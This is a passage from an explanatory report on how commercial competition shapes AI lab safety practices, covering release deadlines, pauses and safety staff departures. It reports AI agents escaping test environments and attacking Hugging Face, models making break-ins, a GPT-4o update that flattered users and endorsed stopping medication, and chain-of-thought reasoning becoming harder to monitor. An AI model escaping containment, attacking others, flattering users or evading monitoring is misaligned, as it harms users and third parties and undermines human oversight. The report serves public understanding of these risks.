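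With an even lower starting figure, below about 11.8%, no value of κ produces the assumed speed, probably because the laboratories would go at least that fast without a prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, though these are not estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future. People who find the surveys more believable can still use the model, but not to blame commercial rivalry in particular.

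The benefit of delay also depends on the assumption in Gan's baseline that safety research is equally productive at every stage, so a laboratory can keep learning while it pauses. Several founders of these companies went into the business because they thought useful safety research needed the most advanced models. If they were right, they would learn less from a long pause at an early stage. If safety knowledge did not accumulate at all, delay in Gan's model would only add months of exposure, and laboratories would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

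The model's most useful conclusion holds despite these doubts and does not depend on the 75%. As long as delay makes development safer and arriving early helps to win customers, each laboratory will delay less than it would if they all decided together. Gan considers only what is good for the companies and leaves out everyone else's losses. Including those losses would strengthen the case for caution, although the public would also have to wait longer for any benefits.

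### People playing a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited participants online, put them in pairs and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of the game's currency.

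Each Unsafe choice raised the player's own risk of a setback. A player who won or tied after choosing Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything earned in the game, depending on the version. Choosing Unsafe in only half the rounds halved that risk.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose Unsafe about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and a separate test of their attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% version later. In an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, the opponent's last move was the best predictor of a player's choice. When two players were level, a player who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if her opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

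The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was barely statistically significant in one full analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimated effect of being ahead was slightly in the opposite direction. A result this close to the threshold needs a repeat experiment, because there were many possible patterns to look for after the main predictions failed. The response to the opponent's last move is more convincing because it appeared in every version of the analysis that included it.

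Companies resemble these players in some ways. They can see roughly what their rivals have released, they do not know when the race will end, and they may feel foolish for being careful while a competitor gains ground. But the players risked only their own winnings, and a setback for one did not hurt the other. When both players chose Unsafe, they earned twice as much in that round as when both chose Safe, so the game lacked the shared danger at the centre of Gan's model. Companies also employ thousands of people, have lawyers, boards and reputations, and can talk to each other before they choose.

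The experiment also had no version without a competitor, so it cannot show that competition makes people take more risks. The results fit a simpler explanation, that people in a race tend to copy what they see. Copying can also protect safety. In the study's mathematical version of the game, the best strategy at a maximum risk of 90% was to start with Safe and then repeat the opponent's last move. Two players using this strategy would play Safe throughout.

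### When a market rewards safety

Real customers often have a reason to prefer a safer product, which neither Gan's model nor the experiment includes. A bank does not want a chatbot that reveals account details, and Mowshowitz lists concerns about data retention among the troubles of Fable, one of Anthropic's newer models. According to Tully, Anthropic had 11,900 corporate customers paying over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. Customers spending that much can ask about security before they sign and leave after a serious failure.

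The law can also make failures expensive. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812, including interest and fees, after its website's chatbot gave him wrong advice about a discounted fare for bereaved travellers. The airline had argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's advice. Companies also have a reason to be careful when they recruit, because one that researchers consider reckless may struggle to hire those with other offers.

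*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several businesses pay to use it in products that compete for the same customers. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Both the provider and the agencies can reduce such errors by paying for more safety training, though each extra batch of training data helps less than the last.

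Competition increases safety among the agencies. An agency whose chatbot causes fewer costly mistakes can lower its price and sell more trips, taking some of those sales from its rivals, so it spends more on safety than would be best for the agencies' combined profits. In Gan's model, laboratories similarly go faster than is good for them as a group because each hopes to take the prize from the others. Competition can therefore encourage caution or haste, depending on which attracts customers.

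The result is less reassuring for frontier laboratories, because they are in the provider's position. The provider's safety work helps every agency, but the provider has to bargain with each one over fees and cannot collect the work's full value. Tsoy finds that it may therefore invest too little in safety. In the Canadian case, too, the airline paid. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety would increase investment, but a strict one would reduce profits and might slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market.

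Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that companies can reduce with more data. This is a sensible limit, because markets work best when mistakes are common enough for buyers to notice and when the buyers themselves suffer from them. A customer can compare two models' rates of bad legal advice after a month of use, but not their chances of helping to start a pandemic, and most of a pandemic's victims would be other people. Liability is also limited to what a company owns, and nobody would be left to sue if everyone died. A laboratory worth $1.5 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to avoid the other $8.5 trillion.

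### The race to the top

Anthropic makes a more ambitious case for competition. It argues that a frontier laboratory can start a "race to the top" by adopting good safety practices and making its rivals want to copy them or embarrassed not to. Customers may come to expect the new practice, regulators may turn it into a rule, and researchers may ask their own employers why they do less. Amodei has given the example of interpretability, which is research that tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Anthropic invested in it before it had much commercial use, and other companies later expanded their own work.

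Written safety policies are another possible example. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. This order fits Anthropic's account but does not prove it, because the British government had also asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and outside groups were promoting the idea. The other companies might have written similar documents without Anthropic's example, although having one to copy probably helped them finish sooner.

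The argument requires Anthropic to keep up with the frontier, because rivals have little reason to imitate a laboratory that has fallen behind. But each powerful model Anthropic releases gives those rivals a reason to speed up, whatever safety document comes with it. If companies behave at all like the players in the experiment, they will copy the model or the safety document, whichever seems to be helping a competitor win.

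Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus makes Anthropic sound like a normal business. He thinks the company also plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, Anthropic may be more careful than it sounds, but it sets a weaker example for others. An executive at a rival firm who read the filing would learn that Anthropic considers self-improving AI essential to its business and will not slow frontier development on its own, which would give her good reason to speed up.

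Anthropic's defenders can cite the founders' argument that others would be racing anyway, and Gan's model partly supports them, since one laboratory's restraint achieves only part of what a common rule would. But the model also predicts that three laboratories would race more slowly than four, so Anthropic has to improve its rivals' behaviour enough to make up for the extra competition. Published policies and interpretability teams are weak evidence that it does, because they cost a company relatively little. A rival holding back a profitable model to match Anthropic's precautions would be much stronger evidence.

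## How release decisions are made under deadline pressure

Deadlines are most likely to weaken a laboratory's precautions in the weeks between a model's training and its launch. In that time, staff have to find out what the model can do, decide whether it is safe enough to sell, and write up the evidence, while other departments prepare for a fixed launch date.

### From the end of training to launch

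Testers start work before training has finished, using copies of the model saved along the way, because waiting for the final version would take too long. The last rounds of training can change how a model behaves, so the company ought to repeat the important tests on the version it plans to release. If the release date is close, it can instead rely on the older results and argue that little has changed.

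The most important tests look for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. A low score may mean the model cannot do the task, or that the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong software tools. Ruling out the second explanation can take weeks, and a lab short of time can easily skip this work because it will still have a score.

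Outside testers, such as government institutes and specialist nonprofits, try to find what the company missed, but they depend on the company for access. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to test GPT-4, while some had less than a week to test o3, a later OpenAI model. One person who tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI's head of safety systems replied that the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI said automated tests had made the work faster.

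Staff then put the results and the planned safeguards before an internal panel. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the chief executive or his appointee decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision. Anthropic's policy that year left the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. By this stage the company may have booked an event and briefed its customers, so a reviewer worried by an odd result has to justify moving the release date.

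The system card comes last, and customers can use a model without one, so a company that runs short of time can launch the model first and publish the card later.

### What OpenAI's directors heard about ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, said in a 2024 interview reported by Hetzner that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." Altman said soon afterwards that he disagreed significantly with her recollection of events.

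OpenAI had finished training the model behind ChatGPT early in 2022 and presented the chatbot as a research preview. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that some executives had feared a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready. Competition may therefore explain why OpenAI hurried, but it does not explain why the company didn't tell the directors beforehand, since that would have taken one email. Nobody has traced a particular harm to the lack of notice, though the launch set off a commercial race that a board responsible for safety might have wanted to discuss first.

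The following month, Altman assured the directors that a safety panel had approved several features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and learned that the panel had not approved the two most controversial ones. One let users train the model further for their own purposes, and the other made it a personal assistant. Altman has denied trying to deceive the board. GPT-4 was still months from its public launch, so the false assurance mattered mainly because it gave the directors a wrong idea of how well the review process was working.

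### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of their most capable models by either company. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used an early GPT-4, and the board had not reviewed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the episode to The New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used OpenAI's technology, but later confirmed that some had and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

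OpenAI's directors learned of "the breach" in India by accident, when an employee asked Tasha McCauley whether she knew about it as she left the board meeting in December 2022. Altman had not mentioned it in many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, said the required review "was kind of completely ignored". Rosie Campbell, formerly of the company's AGI Readiness Team, also raised the Bing release when she testified for Musk's side in 2026.

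Some users complained about strange replies, but nobody has reported serious harm from the Indian tests. Microsoft opened the new Bing to a wider public in February 2023, and within days the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft responded by limiting conversation length. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it under its own name in March, but members of the public were already using the model through Bing.

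The Indian tests are good evidence that a review was skipped, but not that a dangerous model was released. Skipping reviews still matters. If reviews found a serious fault in one model out of fifty, a company that skipped ten reviews would have about an 82% chance of releasing nothing harmful, and its executives might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the reviews had been a waste of time.

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

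OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman. According to Sutskever's memo, Altman had told Mira Murati that the model did not need safety approval, citing the company's general counsel, Jason Kwon. When she checked with Kwon, he replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". An OpenAI representative has since said the matter was "not a big deal".

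Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further at the trial, claiming that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Asked to assume that this was true, David Schizer, the expert on nonprofit governance, said a board cannot accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe, Piedmont Exedra reported. His answer does not establish what happened. Kwon's message supports the charge that Altman misreported his advice, but it does not show whether anyone reviewed the model before its launch, which caused no known harm.

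### A week of tests for GPT-4o

The best-documented complaint about a deadline concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI announced on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic dangers into one week. One person told the newspaper that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to launch, and added, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team said that staff had completed the tests but that the company was rethinking how it did them.

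OpenAI's system card, published in August, describes more than 100 outside testers who had worked with versions of the model since early March. Both this and the account of a one-week limit could be accurate, because the limit applied to a separate set of tests that OpenAI's safety framework required. The Wall Street Journal later reported that an analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. The system card had rated the model's persuasiveness at the bottom of the "medium" range, which was low enough for release.

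In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that GPT-4o had encouraged him and that the company had rushed its safety testing to beat Google. OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if the chatbot contributed to his death, an extra week of the same tests might not have prevented it. Those tests covered weapons, hacking, autonomy and persuasion, and would have revealed little about how the model behaved over months of conversation with a suicidal teenager.

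### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users and endorse their bad ideas. In one widely shared example, it praised a person who said they had stopped taking their medication. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI said that the update had done well in the standard tests and that users in a small trial had liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery, so it trusted the favourable results and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block a launch even when test results were good.

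The update went through most of the normal process, yet it appears to have behaved worse than the version of GPT-4 used in India without its review. OpenAI does not mention a deadline in its account. A commercial motive may still have contributed, because OpenAI trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, and people tend to approve of an assistant that agrees with them. More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to investigate what the testers had noticed.

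### Models released before their safety reports

Several companies have launched a model first and documented its safety later, or not at all.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | Offered it first only to the highest-paying subscribers |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Mid-April 2025 | Described the first version as experimental |
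| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | Said it was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | August 2025 | An adviser said that xAI had tested it for dangerous abilities |

A late report does not prove that the tests were late, since Google and xAI may have had satisfactory results on launch day and not yet written them up. But outsiders could not check this for weeks while the models were in use, and a company has less reason to describe an awkward result fully after launch. The missing documents themselves are not known to have caused serious harm. Google's explanation that the model was "experimental" is rather weak, because anyone could use it and the label did not reduce what it could do.

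### Companies that waited

OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages over nine months in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to produce fake news. Anthropic says it had a version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. ChatGPT came out a few months later and became the market leader. In June 2026, Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its model most capable of hacking. One of its product heads described that launch as "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

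OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 was larger and involved two decisions that many accounts conflate. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a model attempts tasks and adjusts to the scores it receives. Separately, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned reinforcement learning run "remains on hold" while staff carried out smaller ones. The announcement does not indicate that the largest run had begun, so OpenAI seems to have postponed it rather than interrupted it.

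OpenAI gave two reasons. Its AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. The company began to require stronger barriers between models under test and the internet. It also set up a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. Staff are expected to stop the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

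OpenAI estimated that its safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for whatever it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company would not pass this cost on to customers. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI took in about $15 million every five hours in the second quarter, so the lost time probably cost much more than the investigation.

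The pause had less effect on customers. Work on their products continued, and Altman said OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon, though later releases would be affected, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. OpenAI had announced on 7 August that it was slowing Astra's release. It began rolling the model out in early September with a "critical" rating for cybersecurity risk, a first for the company (Fortune, 2026). Later that month, it paused training again after agents escaped from a supposedly secure test environment (Kahn, 2026).

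In August, Anthropic argued that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By the end of November, it had announced a delay of its own, postponing pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant paragraph of an essay by Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company had made it "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

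The essay also describes two earlier decisions. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its systems for detecting misuse were not good enough, and it had limited its own staff's use of another model while it improved monitoring. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) treats the release pause and the six-week delay as the same thing, but a release pause keeps a finished model from customers, whereas a training delay postpones a model that does not yet exist. Neither removed Anthropic's current models from sale. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company was also moving more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment.

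Both companies announced delays and said what they were delaying, but their published statements cannot show what would have happened otherwise. Sceptics quoted by Yicai suggested that a safety pause could become a convenient explanation for a training run that was going badly. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for the later stages anyway. Another replied that faking a pause so publicly would invite an employee to expose it. Anthropic's internal schedule from before the decision and records of how it used its chips in December would do much to settle this. The outside evaluators now working inside the company might be able to check both.

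### Identifying commercial pressure

Frontier laboratories are always competing, so competition alone cannot explain why one release was hurried and another was not. Better evidence that commercial pressure shortened testing would be a testing plan written before anyone chose the launch date, a shorter plan that replaced it, and messages showing that executives refused requests for more time because of a competitor, a customer or a funding round. It would also help to know whether the company had postponed other launches for technical reasons. If it would delay a launch two weeks for a software fault but not for an unfinished safety test, it considers the fault more important.

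GPT-4o comes closest to meeting this standard. The date was fixed, people involved described a compressed process, and Google was about to hold its own event. But the case lacks a document in which someone with authority chose the date over the testers' objections. For ChatGPT, there is a reported fear of competitors but little sign that staff asked for more testing and were refused. The evidence is weakest for the Indian tests, because a misunderstanding between OpenAI and Microsoft about who should ask for approval could have had the same result. Piedmont Exedra reported Campbell's testimony that OpenAI shifted its focus from research toward commercial products while she worked there. Her testimony makes commercial pressure more plausible in all these cases but does not show what caused any one of them.

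The delays show that money does not always decide when a model is released. OpenAI slowed down while, according to Yicai, investors were disappointed that its revenue had grown by only 18% in a quarter. But it had just suffered a public security failure, and carrying on might have done it more harm than stopping. Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models in July, but Amodei said they were not the reason for its delay. The company announced the delay 11 days after listing on the stock market, when its new shareholders could react by selling. If its account is accurate, Anthropic's delay is the stronger example of voluntary restraint. Amodei has said Anthropic could wait longer if its progress on safety and security is not satisfactory by January, by which time its competitors will have had six weeks to gain ground.

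## Safety staff: resources, dissent and departures

Anthropic's plan to move more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment will help only if those people can do the work and influence the company's decisions. They need chips for experiments and access to unreleased models, since new faults tend to appear first in the strongest systems. They also need some confidence that they can object without losing their jobs.

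Access matters because some faults are very hard to detect from outside the company. Companies monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. In OpenAI's Astra models, this text became less useful for monitoring. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) recounts how Tomek Korbak, then an OpenAI researcher, worked on finding the cause. A customer without the training records could hardly have done this.

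Even an influential safety team has to rely on other people's tests if it has no chips to run its own. A team with access but no influence may produce an excellent analysis of a fault in a model that is already on sale.

### The 20% promise

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, on 5 July 2023. The company gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. At the time, developers trained models largely on people's ratings of their answers, a method that stops working once people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. The team hoped to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one, then use vast computing power to run it on alignment research. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years.

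One early experiment, published that December, used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to train GPT-4, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically performed at a level between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, much better than its supervisor but worse than it could have with correct training data.

The wording of the promise gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. "To date" limited it to compute the company had secured by July 2023, so the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI bought more chips. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute then and 400 later, the promised 20 units would be 5% of the later total. OpenAI also did not say in the announcement how it would count the 20%, or when in the four years the team would get it.

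The team seems to have received much less than it was promised, even on a generous reading of the promise. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. In 2026 The New Yorker cited four people who had worked on or closely with the team, who put its share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power. For the promised amount to equal 2% of the total, OpenAI's computing power would have had to grow tenfold in the ten months the team existed. These people were anonymous, and usage records from the time would be better evidence. OpenAI closed the team before providing the rest, though it could argue that it still had three years to do so.

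Sutskever announced his departure on 14 May 2024, and Leike resigned within hours. On 17 May Leike wrote that his team had at times been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI confirmed the same day that it had disbanded the team. The company said it was integrating the members into its wider research to help meet its safety goals. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had "a lot more to do". Leike joined Anthropic later that month, and Schulman followed in August.

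Spreading safety researchers around a company may help them notice problems earlier and get them fixed more easily, because they work beside product teams. But once the team was gone, nobody had the job of asking for the rest of its computing power, and outsiders had no obvious way to check whether OpenAI was still providing it.

### AGI Readiness

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for AGI. Its leader, Miles Brundage, announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving and that OpenAI was moving the team's members to other groups. He wanted to do policy research with more independence and fewer limits on what he could publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier laboratory was ready for AGI, and that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. OpenAI said it supported his decision to work outside the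 industry.

Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified in 2026 about its closure. She said managers had offered her colleagues the chance to find other jobs at OpenAI, but she saw none in which she could do the work she wanted. According to Piedmont Exedra's account of her testimony, she learned at the end of 2024 that both AGI Readiness and Superalignment were to close, though OpenAI had confirmed Superalignment's closure months earlier. Campbell also said under cross-examination that large amounts of computing power were "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Policy work like hers may not need that much computing power, but Leike's research did.

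OpenAI created a smaller Mission Alignment team in September 2024 and disbanded it in February 2026, according to the newsletter Platformer. The company described this as a routine reorganisation. OpenAI had now closed three such teams in under two years, which makes it harder for anyone joining one to rely on the company's plans for it. The closures do not prove that OpenAI did less safety work overall, since it also hired safety researchers in that time.

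### Ways to object

An employee who thinks her company is doing something dangerous will normally raise it with her manager first. This is quick and keeps confidential information inside the company, but the manager may have made the decision she is worried about. She can avoid her manager by using a hotline or going to a more senior executive, though the people she has criticised may still guess who complained.

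A safety researcher can also take concerns to the board. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a Superalignment researcher, says he sent some of OpenAI's directors a memo in 2023 arguing that the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and that the human resources department gave him a warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a safety planning document that he shared with three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. OpenAI says the concerns he raised, including those he took to the board, did not lead to his dismissal.

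Regulators can demand documents that an employee has no right to publish. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts discouraged staff from reporting wrongdoing to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make such reports. Lawmakers can also give critics a public hearing. Julie Menin, the Speaker of New York's City Council, urged AI whistleblowers to testify while the council considered several AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

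Going to the press can bring attention within hours, but the source loses control of the story and may make things harder for colleagues. In September 2026, The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra that could make models harder to monitor. Korbak and colleagues deny being its source and say the leak undermined their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on such designs.

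An employee who resigns can usually speak more freely, as long as her contract allows it. At OpenAI, many contracts did not.

### The exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the shares or similar rights they had already earned. The agreement also forbade those who signed to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign and expected to lose about $1.7 million, which he said was about 85% of his family's wealth.

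The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, the day OpenAI confirmed the end of Superalignment. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel equity. In a sworn declaration the following year, the former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. OpenAI did not comment directly on this (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*). The signature proves that Altman approved the documents, but he may not have read or remembered that clause.

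By then Markov worked for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he told Goldman that much of his life savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk's lawsuit succeeded.

Within a week of the first Vox article, OpenAI released most former employees from their promises not to criticize the company. The threat to cancel their shares had worked without OpenAI carrying it out, and people who left quietly before then may have withheld criticism to keep their shares.

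On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier laboratories, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about AI. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism from staff, and to provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Their most controversial request was that companies not punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. OpenAI answered that it agreed on the need for debate and already had an anonymous hotline. It did not accept the request about confidential information, which would have let employees decide when the company's own procedures had failed.

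### The law since 2026

California and the European Union have since given some staff legal protection.

| | California's frontier AI law | EU whistleblower rules |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act |
| Who has protection | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers generally, including contractors and former staff |
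| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Breaches of EU law, now including the AI Act |
| To whom | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate | The company or a public authority, in either order |
| Going to the press | No specific protection | Protected in limited cases, such as imminent danger or inaction by the authorities |

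California law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

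These laws would help a tester who found that her company had hidden a model's ability to design a biological weapon. They would probably have done little for Leike, because giving a safety team too few chips is not in itself illegal or a specific danger. California's new protection would also exclude many engineers who make models more capable, although the state's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report illegal conduct. The EU rules cover more people, but it is doubtful how much they help someone employed in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

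### The resignations of 2026

Two researchers, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, resigned in the same week of February. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, wrote that the "world is in peril" and described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his research but that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of its broader safeguards. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as the company began its first tests of advertising in ChatGPT, according to *AI researchers resign from Anthropic and OpenAI citing safety concerns*. She argued in The New York Times that users had confided in the chatbot and that advertising would tempt OpenAI to exploit what they had revealed. OpenAI says that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers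 and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September attracted far more attention. His posts had 169 million views within five days, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly supported parts of Coxon's account. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human.

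*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, but had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", as paddo reported, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building.

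About two weeks before Coxon resigned, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that politicians will not restrain AI development while the public cannot see what the companies are doing. He hopes to show that independent checks are possible.

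David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned by early October after three and a half years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called OpenAI's culture "broken". He objected to its practice of releasing systems and then improving the safeguards as it found faults, arguing that the failures grow as systems become more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) also reports OpenAI's reply that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The company said it was strengthening security and expanding its work with outside evaluators.

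### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety staff, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to a 1 October Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

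The three gave different accounts of what had happened to them:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, without putting it in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still making the rules during the investigation.
- Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had permission to use the account for recruiting and later asked for someone to remove her access, which the IT department failed to do. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.
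- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models easy to monitor. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its short-term interests.

OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations of its rules on information, but did not describe them (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

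Without the rules in force at the time and the messages, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished real misconduct or used minor breaches to remove people it found inconvenient. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish details about people it has dismissed. The researchers also deny an allegation about a shared board-level memo, and say nobody at OpenAI raised that allegation with them. They have an obvious interest in defending their reputations, as does OpenAI in defending its decision.

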